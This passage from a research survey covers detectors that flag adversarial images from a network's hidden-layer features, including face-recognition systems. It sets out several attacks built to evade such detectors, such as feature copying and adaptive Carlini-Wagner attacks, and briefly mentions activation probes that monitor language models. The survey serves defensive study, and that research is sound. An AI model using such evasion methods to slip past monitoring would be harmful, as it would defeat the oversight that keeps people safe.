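Cats are the nearest class to both P and Q, but Q scores far lower. If the features of cats follow a bell-shaped distribution, about 11% of genuine cats lie at least as far out as P, and about two in a billion at least as far out as Q. An attack that pushes a picture in a direction where genuine pictures hardly vary therefore stands out, even if the push is small.

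Lee and colleagues added two refinements. Before scoring, they changed each picture slightly in the direction that raises its score, which tends to widen the gap between the scores of normal and abnormal pictures. They also computed a score at the end of each block of layers and combined the scores using weights fitted by logistic regression. The next table gives AUCs for a ResNet, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. The rows for unseen attacks are for detectors trained only on FGSM.

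| Detector | Attacks | FGSM | Basic Iterative | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and confidence | Seen | 0.812 | 0.823 | 0.811 | 0.559 |
| LID | Seen | 0.997 | 0.963 | 0.885 | 0.822 |
| Mahalanobis | Seen | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.916 | 0.958 |
| Density and confidence | Unseen | – | 0.162 | 0.768 | 0.563 |
| LID | Unseen | – | 0.954 | 0.719 | 0.775 |
| Mahalanobis | Unseen | – | 0.989 | 0.781 | 0.939 |

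The Mahalanobis detector had the highest AUC in every column. LID reached 0.99 on Carlini-Wagner in Ma and colleagues' tests but only 0.82 here, so its score depended a good deal on the network and the attack settings. The Mahalanobis method also beat LID in Wang and colleagues' later tests on faces.

Lee and colleagues also used the Mahalanobis distances to classify pictures by choosing the nearest class, and matched the accuracy of the network's own last layer. The same class averages could therefore serve for both recognition and detection, which is relevant to whether features can hold both a label and a trace of an attack.

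A low Mahalanobis score means only that a picture is unusual. Lee and colleagues' method separated unaltered SVHN pictures of house numbers from unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures with an AUC of 0.991, using a ResNet that had not been trained on house numbers. On a face system, the score could therefore cause false alarms for photographs with unusual poses or poor lighting, the kind that Goswami's detector often flagged by mistake.

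### Neighbours and paths

The remaining detectors check more directly whether a picture keeps company with the class the network names. Carrara, Falchi and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting adversarial example attacks to deep neural networks*, looked up the 1,000 training pictures whose features were closest to those of the new picture $q$. They then computed what share of these neighbours belonged to the predicted class $c$, giving closer ones more weight:

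$$s(q,c)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,\mathbf 1\{c_i=c\}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{d(q,x_i)^2}$$

Here $c_i$ is the class of neighbour $x_i$, and $\mathbf 1\{c_i=c\}$ is 1 if $c_i$ matches the predicted class $c$ and 0 if it doesn't. With three neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 2, the weights are 1, 0.25 and 0.25. If only the third neighbour belongs to the predicted class, the score is 0.25 / 1.5, or 0.17.

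The method needs examples of attacks only to choose a cut-off. Carrara and colleagues tested it on OverFeat, an early ImageNet classifier, with one correctly classified photograph from each of the 1,000 classes. They attacked the photographs with FGSM and with L-BFGS, a slower attack that searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. At the cut-off where both kinds of error were equally common, accuracy was 83.5% for FGSM and 86.5% for L-BFGS. A much lower cut-off kept more than 98% of the genuine photographs and detected over 40% of the FGSM attacks and over half of the L-BFGS attacks.

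The attacks the detector missed were often ones that made the network confuse similar things. The network took a basenji (a breed of dog) for an Arctic fox, and the image scored 0.13 and passed as genuine. A bikini that the network took for a pomegranate scored 0.01. Massoli and colleagues likewise found that attacks on face recognition were hardest to detect when the network mistook a person for someone who looked similar.

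Papernot and McDaniel extended the search for neighbours to every layer. Their method, the Deep k-Nearest Neighbors classifier, finds the 75 nearest training pictures at each layer and counts how many have a label other than $j$:

$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\lambda=1}^{l}\big|\{i\in\Omega_\lambda:i\neq j\}\big|$$

$\Omega_\lambda$ is the collection of neighbours' labels at layer $\lambda$. To judge whether a count is high, the method compares it with the counts for a separate set $A$ of genuine pictures under their correct labels:

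$$p_j(x)=\frac{|\{\alpha\in A:\alpha\ge\alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}$$

The system answers with the label that has the largest $p_j$, and that value is the credibility of the answer. In a network with four layers, each picture has 300 neighbours. Suppose 180 of them disagree with the chosen label. If 15 of 750 genuine pictures had 180 or more disagreeing neighbours, the credibility is 15 / 750, or 2%.

This procedure hardly affected accuracy on ordinary images, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN and from 93.4% to 93.6% on a set of traffic signs. Papernot and McDaniel reported that attacks from existing algorithms received low credibility. Untampered pictures from classes missing from the training data also received low credibility, averaging below 10%, so here too a low score did not necessarily indicate an attack.

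Carrara, Becarelli and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial examples detection in features distance spaces*, used a picture's whole path through the network to detect whether it was adversarial. Massoli and colleagues later applied this detector to faces, with people in place of object classes. The original network was ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes. The detector used one distance per class at each of the network's 16 blocks, or 16,000 distances for each picture.

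Carrara and colleagues reported that the detector could recognise pictures from several kinds of attack, and called the results preliminary. They allowed large changes to the pictures, between 20 and 80 brightness levels out of 255, and the attackers again knew nothing about the detector.

### Which layers were informative

The studies disagree about where in a network the trace is clearest. Carrara, Falchi and colleagues made the most detailed comparison in *Adversarial image detection in deep neural networks*. They applied the neighbour score at 12 successive points of InceptionV3, another ImageNet classifier. They tested two attacks, each of which could change pixels by up to 16 levels. One was single-step FGSM, and the other took 20 small steps towards a random wrong class. The table gives accuracy at eight of these points, using the cut-off where both kinds of error were equally common.

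| Point in the network | FGSM | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3% | 60.9% |
| 4 | 63.8% | 68.8% |
| 6 | 68.0% | 80.0% |
| 8 | 71.6% | 85.0% |
| 9 | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| 10 | 74.4% | 78.3% |
| 11 | 74.4% | 71.4% |
| 12 (last) | 74.5% | 52.8% |

For the iterative attack, detection accuracy rose to 85.0% about two thirds of the way through the network and then dropped almost to chance. Carrara and colleagues explained that the first layers do not yet represent classes well and that the attack controls the last layers. FGSM, a cruder attack, did not gain that control, and its images remained detectable through the last layer.

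Metzen and colleagues also got their best results for FGSM and the iterative attacks from a middle layer, but for DeepFool they got them from the last of the positions they tried. Lee and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score often worked better at earlier blocks than at the final features, including for DeepFool.

Ma and colleagues, by contrast, found that LID was of little use in their CIFAR-10 network until the fully connected layers near the end of its 26 successive operations. It separated the Carlini-Wagner images best at the last operation, which outputs the class probabilities.

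A difference between the measures may explain part of the conflict. Carrara's score depends on whether a picture's neighbours share its predicted label, and a successful attack can move the picture among such neighbours in the last layer. LID ignores labels and depends only on how the neighbours are spaced. An attack can put a picture among the buses but in a spot where few genuine buses would be. If so, a layer may be useful to one detector but not to another, and one detector's poor score at a layer is little evidence that the layer lacks information.

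The measures also differ in how easily they can be applied to faces. Density, Mahalanobis distance and the neighbour scores all compare a picture with training examples grouped by class, so Deb and colleagues' objection about a fixed set of people applies to them in their original form. LID and the attached detector of Metzen and colleagues need no class labels when applied to a new picture.

### Work since 2025

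The idea of a path through the layers has come back in a simpler form. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, dropped the trained detector and used only cosine similarity. At each layer $l$ they averaged the features of the training pictures in class $c$ and scaled the result to length 1, which gives a centre $\mu_c^l$. For a new picture with features $h^l$, the score for the class is a weighted sum over the layers:

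$$S_c=\sum_{l}\omega_l\,\cos\big(h^l,\mu_c^l\big)$$

The method flags a picture if its best score over all the classes falls below a threshold of 0.6855. Suppose there are two layers, each with a weight of 0.5. A genuine picture of a cat might have similarities of 0.7 and 0.9 to the cat centres, which gives a score of 0.8. An altered picture of a cat might have similarities of 0.7 and 0.3 to the cat centres, and 0.3 and 0.8 to the dog centres, which gives scores of 0.5 and 0.55. The method flags the altered picture because it doesn't match either class well at both layers, so both scores are below the threshold.

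Sun and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and allowed changes of up to 8 levels out of 255. On a ResNet-20 whose late layers cluster each class tightly, the method detected 80.28% of the adversarial images. On a standard ResNet-18, they reported an accuracy of 82.8%. They left out the last, most tightly clustered layers because adversarial images looked too similar to genuine ones there.

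They also used the path to recover the correct class of pictures the detector flagged, by taking a vote among three of the earlier layers. Each layer's vote was the class with the nearest centre.

| Network and method | Accuracy on genuine pictures | Accuracy on adversarial pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, standard training | 92.03% | 4.91% |
| ResNet-20, layer paths | 82.77% | 44.17% |
| ResNet-20, adversarial training | 77.64% | 52.94% |
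| ResNet-18, standard training | 92.24% | 4.9% |
| ResNet-18, layer paths | 80.01% | 46.1% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 78.48% | 50.74% |

This is good evidence for the idea these detectors share. The final layer classified about 5% of the attacked pictures correctly, but the earlier layers still placed many of them nearest to their true class. That would not have happened if the attack had moved the pictures away from their true classes from the first layer on.

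The method is less impressive as a detector. It changes the network's answer only for pictures it flags. Accuracy on genuine pictures fell by 9 points on ResNet-20 and 12 points on ResNet-18, so it must have flagged at least 9% and 12% of them. FaceGuard's pixel detector flagged 0.3% of genuine pictures. Sun and colleagues say that their method uses no prior information about attacks, but they set the threshold by comparing genuine with adversarial pictures and chose the voting layers by their accuracy on adversarial ones. Both choices may suit AutoPGD better than other attacks.

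Developers now monitor the internal activations of language models for a related purpose, to spot harmful or manipulative prompts as the model processes them. They commonly do this with probes trained on those activations.

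## The view that the signal fails against an attacker who knows the detector

Most detection scores come from attacks aimed only at the recognition network. Sceptics accept that hidden layers often reveal such attacks, but doubt that this provides any security. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for a picture that gets the wrong label and produces ordinary-looking features in those layers.

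### Copying another picture's features

This concern predates most of the detectors. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) took a source picture and a guide picture from different classes. They changed the source slightly, usually by at most 10 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel value, until its activations at a chosen layer were close to the guide's. Massoli and colleagues later used this method on faces as the deep features attack.

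The main experiments used FC7, the last hidden layer of CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier. In 100 random pairs of source and guide pictures, CaffeNet never gave the altered picture the source's label, and in 95 it gave the guide's label. Other networks gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

A wrong label alone would not defeat a detector that uses features, so Sabour and colleagues also checked whether the copied features looked natural. In 71% of pairs, the altered picture had exactly the same three nearest neighbours at FC7 as the guide. They also fitted a bell-shaped distribution to genuine pictures near the guide, and the altered pictures fitted it well. A third test found that the altered pictures lay inside the cluster of genuine pictures, since its members lay all around them rather than in roughly one direction, as they would from outside.

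Images from an attack that targeted only the label did much worse on the neighbour and distribution tests. Detectors based on density or neighbours were designed for such attacks, and an attack that copies features removes the difference these detectors measure.

Copying was much harder in early layers. With a limit of 10 levels, the distance between the altered picture's FC7 features and the guide's was, on average, 12% of the source's original distance. At the second convolutional layer, 66% of the distance remained, and 45% remained even with a limit of 25 levels. When Sabour and colleagues reconstructed pictures from the activations, those from early layers resembled the source and those from late layers resembled the guide.

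The attack worked about as well at FC7 on an untrained network with random orthogonal weights. The weakness may therefore come partly from the structure of deep networks, not only from what they learn to discard. Copying sometimes failed on handwritten digits, on low-resolution pictures and on a network fine-tuned for photographic styles. Face networks are also specialised, but copying nearly always worked in Massoli and colleagues' tests.

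### Attacks that use real evidence

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers learn faint patterns that people cannot see but that predict the label, and that attacks change these patterns. If so, an altered picture might look normal inside a network.

They define this for two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature $f$ is any number computed from the picture, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst change $\delta$ that the attacker may make:

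$$\text{useful: }\ \mathbb E\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0\qquad\qquad \text{robust: }\ \mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

If a feature has an average agreement of 0.3 with the label and an attacker can lower that agreement by 0.5, to −0.2, the feature is useful but not robust. A feature with an agreement of 0.7 that an attacker can lower by only 0.1 is both useful and robust.

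Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels looked wrong to show that attacks use such features. For each CIFAR-10 picture, they chose a class at random, altered the picture slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to that class, and relabelled it with that class. If they altered a picture of a dog to be classified as a cat, they labelled it a cat. They then trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary pictures with their true labels.

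The new classifier was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every picture of one class received the same wrong label, so a classifier that relied on the visible content would learn the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The faint changes must have contained patterns that also occur in genuine pictures of the new class.

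If an attack adds real evidence for another class, the network's response may resemble its response to a genuine member of that class. This fits Deb and colleagues' suggestion that an attack on a face looks like a change of identity. But an altered picture of a dog still shows a dog's ears and muzzle, so a detector could still look for pictures whose visible and invisible evidence support different classes.

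Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that some adversarial pictures do not use predictive patterns, because Preetum Nakkiran had constructed such pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that adversarial examples are instead caused by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

### Ten detectors tested in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 images or both. Three use hidden layers: the attached network of Metzen and colleagues, the density measure of Feinman and colleagues, and Li and Li's chain of simple classifiers, applied to successive convolutional layers.

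"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tests detectors against three attackers. The first doesn't know that a detector exists. The second knows its design but not its trained weights or exact training data. The third knows everything about the detector. All three use versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which is stronger than the attacks in most of the papers that proposed the detectors.

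The table shows the three feature detectors and two others. One is Feinman's uncertainty measure, which switches off random units and checks whether the output changes. The other is the pixel classifier of Gong, Wang and Ku, a design that later did very well in FaceGuard's tests. The last column shows how much each detector increased the average size of the change an attacker needed, compared with an undefended network.

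| Detector | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker who knows everything |
|---|---|---|
| Metzen (hidden layer) | CIFAR-10: caught 81%, flagged 28% of genuine pictures | CIFAR-10: evaded, change 34% larger |
| Li and Li (hidden layers) | First stage caught 62% on MNIST and 56% on CIFAR-10, flagged 37% and 40% of genuine pictures | – |
| Feinman, density (last hidden layer) | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: evaded, change 86% larger |
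| Feinman, uncertainty (varying output) | Caught 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | Evaded in 98% of cases, change 80% larger on MNIST and about five times as large on CIFAR-10 |
| Gong, Wang and Ku (pixels) | Caught 98% on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, catching 70% meant flagging 40% of genuine pictures | MNIST: always evaded, change 13% larger |

Two of the feature detectors did badly even against the unaware attacker. Metzen's detector had caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA pictures in the same study, so its weaker result came from the change of attack. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the altered pictures had a higher density score than their originals, meaning that they looked more typical of their new class than the originals did of theirs.

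Carlini and Wagner considered the uncertainty measure the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken". Their first attack with full knowledge of the detector failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the pictures. They then formulated the attacker's goal better, and the new attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, the detector would have looked much safer than it was. The successful changes were invisible on CIFAR-10 and close to noticeable on MNIST.

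The pixel classifier did no better than the feature detectors. Another pixel method worked on MNIST only because the borders of genuine digits are almost always perfectly black, while attacks usually leave faint marks there. This difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers knew of no intrinsic property that separates adversarial pictures from genuine ones.

### Later tests of detectors

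Ma and colleagues proposed local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) after this study and tried an attack that took it into account, but the attack never succeeded. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, explained that LID depends on which genuine pictures are nearest. Those change as the attacker alters the picture, so the gradient is a poor guide to a lower score. The failure showed that evasive pictures were hard to search for, but it was little evidence of whether they existed.

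Athalye and colleagues found pictures that fooled both the classifier and the LID detector, without using any knowledge of the detector. They attacked only the classifier and continued until it was highly confident in the wrong class. Changes of at most 1.5% of the pixel range, or about four brightness levels, cut the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector passed 97% of the altered pictures as genuine, compared with 98% of the unaltered ones. This suggests that a high LID is a by-product of certain attacks. Ma and colleagues told Athalye's group that they had not intended LID as a defence.

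By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some test against an informed attacker. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen of them and lowered the accuracy of every one. Two of the cases show how far feature copying reaches:

- A detector by Roth and colleagues checks whether a picture's class scores shift when noise is added. Its designers claimed a 71.4% detection rate for changes of up to 8 levels. An attack that copied the scores of a genuine picture from another class cut this to between 10% and 17%. A version that also allowed for the noise cut it to 0%, below the false-positive rate.
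- A classifier with a detection step by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma reads features from an intermediate layer of a VGG network. Copying those features from a genuine picture of another class succeeded every time.

The attack is general because a detector that scores the copied features gives nearly the same result as it would for the genuine picture. Tramèr and colleagues expect copying to work less well on networks trained to resist attacks, whose features are harder to imitate.

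The defence that held up best, by Yin and colleagues, also relied on training with adversarial pictures, using one detector for each class. At a false positive rate of 5%, its robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37% in one version and from 30% to 11% in another. Tramèr and colleagues claim only that the designers of the thirteen defences tested them too weakly, not that the ideas behind them are worthless.

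Recent detector papers test against attackers who know the detector. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another, includes attacks that aim to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. *USAD* (2026) gives the attacker full access to the classifier and the detector on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attacker maximises the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic, so the attack is penalised for images that look suspicious to the detector.

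For faces, Kilany and Mahfouz warn that attackers can bypass many detection schemes. Among the face studies described earlier, the closest to a test of this is the FaceGuard ablation in which the generator trained against the pixel detector and reduced the detector's accuracy to chance.

### Robust detection implies robust classification

A broken detector proves little about the next one. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a result that covers all of them. He treats the classifier and detector as one system $f$, which either gives a label or rejects the picture, written $\bot$. For a genuine picture $x$ with label $y$, the system is robust at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every picture within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either answers $y$ or rejects. Its robust risk is the share of genuine pictures for which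 this fails:

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{det}}(f)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\le\epsilon}\mathbf 1\big\{f(x)\ne y\ \text{ or }\ f(\hat x)\notin\{y,\bot\}\big\}\Big]$$

The theorem turns any such system into a classifier $g$ that never rejects, and whose robust risk at distance $\epsilon/2$ is no higher than that of $f$ at $\epsilon$. Given a picture, $g$ works as follows:

1. It runs $f$. If $f$ gives a label, $g$ gives the same one.
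2. If $f$ rejects the picture, $g$ searches everything within $\epsilon/2$ for a picture that $f$ accepts, and gives that picture's label. If there is none, it guesses.

Suppose $f$ is robust at 8 brightness levels for a photograph of a cat, and an attacker changes the photograph by up to 4 levels. If $f$ accepts the altered picture, it must call it a cat, because the change is within 8 levels. If $f$ rejects it, the search covers every picture within 4 levels of the altered one. These include the original photograph, which $f$ accepts, so the search will find at least one accepted picture.

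The search may find a different picture first. That picture is at most 4 levels from the altered one, which is at most 4 from the original, so by the triangle inequality it is at most 8 levels from the original. Within that range $f$ can only output "cat" or reject, and it did not reject this picture, so the label is "cat".

A number line shows why the distance halves. Put a genuine cat at 0 and a genuine dog at 9, with $f$ robust at distance 8 for both. Every point from 1 to 8 is within 8 of both animals, so $f$ must reject it. For an altered cat at 4, the search runs from 0 to 8 and finds accepted points only below 1, all of them cats. For an altered dog at 5, it runs from 1 to 9 and finds accepted points only above 8, all of them dogs. At 4.5, it runs from 0.5 to 8.5 and may find either animal, so the guarantee ends there.

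The construction can't be used in practice because its search is too large. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and if each can move by up to 4 levels either way, the search covers up to $9^{3072}$ pictures, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ gives an equally inefficient detector robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects any picture that has a differently labelled picture within $\epsilon/2$ of it.

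### What the theorem says about published claims

Researchers have studied robust classification for longer than detection, and with better tests, so they can use the theorem to judge claims about detection. Tramèr estimated the robust accuracy implied by the results of 14 published detectors, subtracting the rates of false positives, missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary errors from 100%. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these were 20%, 19% and 5%, which leaves 56%. The best classifier he knew of reached only 10% at half the distance.

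The next table gives five more cases. Distances are either the largest change to any pixel value, in levels out of 255, or the Euclidean length of the whole change.

| Detector | Data and distance | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID (Ma) | MNIST, length 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10, length 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis (Lee) | CIFAR-10, 20 levels | at least 81% | 59% |
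| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, length 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | at least 66% | 79% |

The results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far more robust than any then known, though none of the papers claimed such an advance. Tramèr thinks it more likely that most of the detectors were tested only against fixed attacks, and that their scores do not hold for every attack of the same size.

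Passing this check doesn't prove that a detector is secure either. The claims made for Roth's detector were plausible, but Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to 0%.

The theorem doesn't prove that robust detection is impossible. People recognise altered pictures, so robust classifiers must exist in some form. A robust detector could also exist without a matching efficient classifier, if unlimited computing made robust classification much easier. Tramèr doubts this, because current evidence suggests that robust classification is limited by training data, and his construction needs no more data than the original detector did.

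He proved the theorem for classifiers with a fixed list of labels, but the argument also applies to face verification. For a given enrolled photograph, every query image has a correct answer, "match" or "no match", so the system is a classifier with two labels. The proof compares only distances between query images, so it holds whether or not the person appeared in the training data.

FaceGuard's detector flagged 0.3% of genuine photographs and missed no PGD faces, and ArcFace rejected about 0.2% of genuine pairs. If those rates held for every change as large as the PGD ones, the theorem would give a verifier that still matched about 99.5% of genuine pairs after any change half that size. In the same tests, adversarially trained versions of ArcFace matched only 11% to 17% of pairs across the six attacks. The comparison is rough because those attacks were at full size and some were learned,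 but it is a reason to treat FaceGuard's score as applying only to the attacks tested.

The theorem does not cover some face attacks. It requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual measure of a patch's size does not. A guarantee about small pixel changes would also be of little use against GFLM, which warps the face. Massoli and colleagues reported only an AUC, which is not enough to derive a useful bound.

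### Attackers who know less

Carlini and Wagner's second attacker has no copy of the detector, which defenders say is true of most real attackers. Keeping the trained weights secret helped only a little. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of Metzen's detector on separate halves of the data and attacked one of them. Of the pictures that evaded it, 84% also evaded the other, and making the changes to the pictures 28% larger raised this to 98%. Against the density measure on MNIST, an attacker with 5% of the training data did as well as one who knew everything.

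Face systems have other parts that an attacker may not know. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) varied the program that finds and crops the face. Attacks were strongest when the attacker and the system used the same program. For LowKey, an obfuscation attack, the average score for the effect on the embedding went from −0.58 to +0.56 when the attacker used MTCNN but the system used Dlib. The more the two crops differed, the weaker the attack became.

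Attackers can also design attacks for networks they cannot inspect. Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019) did this with a form of feature copying in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*. Athalye and colleagues advise designers to assume at least that an attacker knows the network's architecture and training method and can submit queries. An operator can still limit the number of queries, which would hinder attacks that need many attempts, such as Carlini's on AmI.

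### Higher costs and remaining evidence

A detector can be worth having even if a determined attacker can evade it, because it stops people who use a published attack unchanged and forces others to make larger changes. The largest increase on CIFAR-10 was fivefold, for Feinman's uncertainty measure, and the pictures still looked normal. Whether a similar increase would make an altered face noticeable depends on how small the original change was.

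Evasion is also weaker evidence about the features than it may seem, because an informed attacker produces different pictures from an uninformed one. Metzen's detector failed on the informed attacker's pictures, but it had recognised 99% of the FGSM and JSMA ones, so the hidden layer did carry a trace of those attacks. Deb and colleagues claim that face features hold little information about existing attacks like these, and a successful evasion neither supports nor refutes that claim.

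Feature copying comes closest to removing the information. If an attacker exactly matched a genuine photograph's activations at one layer, no detector using only that layer or later ones could tell the two images apart. But Sabour and colleagues made inexact copies, whose early-layer activations still resembled those of the source image. They left open whether a trained detector could recognise such images.

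Massoli and colleagues' results on faces give a partial answer. Their detector recognised targeted copies well but untargeted ones much less reliably. Their attacker copied only the features used for recognition and ignored the detector. An attacker who knew the detector would also have to make the earlier layers look normal. Sabour and colleagues found those layers the hardest to copy, but evading the detector might not require an exact copy.

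## What face features keep besides identity

Deb and colleagues' claim about intermediate features depends on how much information besides identity remains in a network trained to recognize faces. If none remained, an attack could appear in the features only as a change of identity. Researchers have tested this by trying to predict other properties from the features, such as head angle, whether the person wears glasses, and the type of camera.

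### Absent, hard to read or weak

A statement that features hold little information about attacks could describe three different situations.

The features may keep no trace of the alteration. In that case, altered and genuine photographs produce the same distribution of features, and a detector that uses only those features can do no better than chance.

The trace may be present but hard for a probe to detect. Suppose a layer has two activations, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. They always have the same sign in genuine photographs and opposite signs in altered ones. If half the photographs are altered, a probe that applies a cut-off to a weighted sum of the two activations can label at most three quarters of the photographs correctly, while a probe that multiplies the activations can label them all correctly.

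Or the trace may be easy to read but weak. Suppose one activation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 0 for genuine photographs and 0.5 for altered ones. The best rule is a cut-off at 0.25, which is right only 60% of the time on an equal mix of the two. A more complex classifier can't improve on that using this activation alone. But if 25 activations each carried a trace this weak and varied independently, a cut-off on their sum would be right 89% of the time.

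A detector's low score doesn't show which of these situations caused it.

### What a later layer can hold

Mutual information measures how much the features reduce uncertainty about something else, here whether someone has altered the photograph. With equal numbers of genuine and altered photographs, 1 bit means that the features settle the question and 0 bits means that they don't help at all. Let $A$ stand for whether the photograph is altered, $Q$ for the complete output of one layer and $R$ for a later layer that the network computes from $Q$ alone. The data-processing inequality then states that

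$$I(A;Q)\ \ge\ I(A;R)$$

For example, suppose an activation is −1 for every genuine photograph and −3 for every altered one, so it carries 1 bit of information about whether a photograph was altered. Many networks next apply a step that replaces negative numbers with 0. Both values become 0, the information falls to 0 bits, and no later layer can recover it. A step that doubled each activation would lose no information, so the two sides would be equal.

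Any information about an attack in the embedding must therefore have been in the earlier layers too. Those layers may still hold plenty of information about the attack even if a probe finds none in the embedding.

The inequality limits the information in a later layer, but that layer can still be easier to read. Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, tested this with yaw, the angle of a head's turn to the left or right. They fitted a linear probe to 3,000 photographs at each of four layers of an FR network and tested it on 2,000 others. They also trained a second neural network to estimate the mutual information between yaw and the features.

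| Layer | Error in predicted yaw | Estimated information |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier convolutional layer | 11.42° | 1.36 |
| Later convolutional layer | 8.64° | 1.48 |
| Final pooling layer | 11.57° | 1.23 |
| Embedding | 11.65° | 0.59 |

The error fell by about a quarter between the two convolutional layers, and the information estimate rose. Neither result violates the inequality. The later layer may have arranged the information in a form that suits a linear probe. The probe also used only 11 of the earlier layer's 1,024 channels and 42 of the later layer's 2,048, and this type of network has shortcuts that carry data around some layers, so the features were not the complete outputs that the inequality requires.

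The information estimate is a lower bound, so a low value may mean only that the second network failed to find a pattern. From the pooling layer to the embedding, the estimate fell by half while the linear probe's error hardly changed.

Dhar and colleagues also tracked the embedding during training. As it became better at recognizing identity, the error in yaw rose from 9.40° after 25,000 training steps to 11.65° after 200,000. The error in age was 8.06 years after 50,000 steps and 8.11 after 200,000. Training removed some information about pose, which is consistent with Deb and colleagues' view, but had much less effect on information about age.

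### Why a successful attack gets past the network's training

A network is invariant to a change in an image if the change does not alter the embedding. Identity training encourages invariance to whatever varies among photographs of the same person. Ordinary training photographs contain no adversarial patterns, so this training does not directly encourage invariance to them.

An attack can only succeed by changing the embedding, so the network is not invariant to the changes that fool it. The argument that training discards irrelevant detail therefore fails for those changes. However, the attack may look like a change of identity in the embedding.

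Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, compared how embeddings respond to different kinds of change. They used a generative model to vary one attribute at a time in pictures of 40 synthetic people, and recorded the direction in which each embedding moved. Their measure is

$$\mathcal{E}=\mathbb{E}\big[1-v(e)\cdot v(e')\big]$$

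where $e$ and $e'$ are nearby embeddings of the same person, and $v$ is the direction of movement, scaled to length 1. If all the embeddings move in the same direction, $\mathcal{E}$ is 0. If their directions are at right angles on average, it is 1. Leroy and colleagues interpret a high value as a sign of invariance. For FaceNet, ArcFace and a third network, AdaFace, the values were highest for attributes such as contrast and illumination, and lowest for head angle and age.

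The measure is also relevant to how easily an attribute can be read from the embeddings, because a linear probe works better when changing the attribute moves every embedding in the same direction than when the directions are scattered. But the method scales every movement to the same length, so a high value doesn't show that the embeddings barely moved. Changes in contrast, for example, might move them far but in many different directions, in which case the embeddings would contain information about contrast that is hard to read. Leroy and colleagues did not test adversarial changes.

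They showed that invariance depends on the training data. When they trained ArcFace and AdaFace further on pictures in which only one attribute varied, the measure for that attribute rose more than it did after training on pictures in which a different attribute varied. *The Good, the Better, and the Best* (2026) instead made the embeddings unlearn attributes unrelated to identity. This improved face verification, so training without unlearning must have left some of those attributes in the embeddings.

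### Reading pose, glasses and blur from embeddings

In *Face and Image Representation in Deep CNN Features*, Parde, Castillo and colleagues (2017) trained linear classifiers on the final features of two FR networks. They had 24,502 images of 500 people and used 18,000 for training and the rest for testing. The classifiers predicted yaw to within 8.1° on one network and 8.6° on the other, and distinguished still photographs from video frames with 87.1% and 93.3% accuracy.

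Most of the images in the second task were video frames. *Unconstrained Face Verification using Deep CNN Features* (2015) gives 5,397 stills and 20,412 frames for the full data set, so always answering "video" would be right about 79% of the time. The better network was right about 93% of the time. On a third task, deciding whether a face was looking roughly level or clearly up or down, the networks were right 77.0% and 71.5% of the time. Most faces were roughly level, and Parde and colleagues give no score for guessing, so these figures may not show that the features helped.

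They also split the data by image rather than by person, so frames from the same video could appear in both the training and test sets. A classifier could therefore have succeeded partly by recognising a person or scene from the training set.

The amount of pose information in the features varied from person to person. For one person, 55% of the 320 features differed significantly between frontal and profile photographs, but for George W. Bush, only 2.5% did. A probe for some other property might also work for some people and fail for others.

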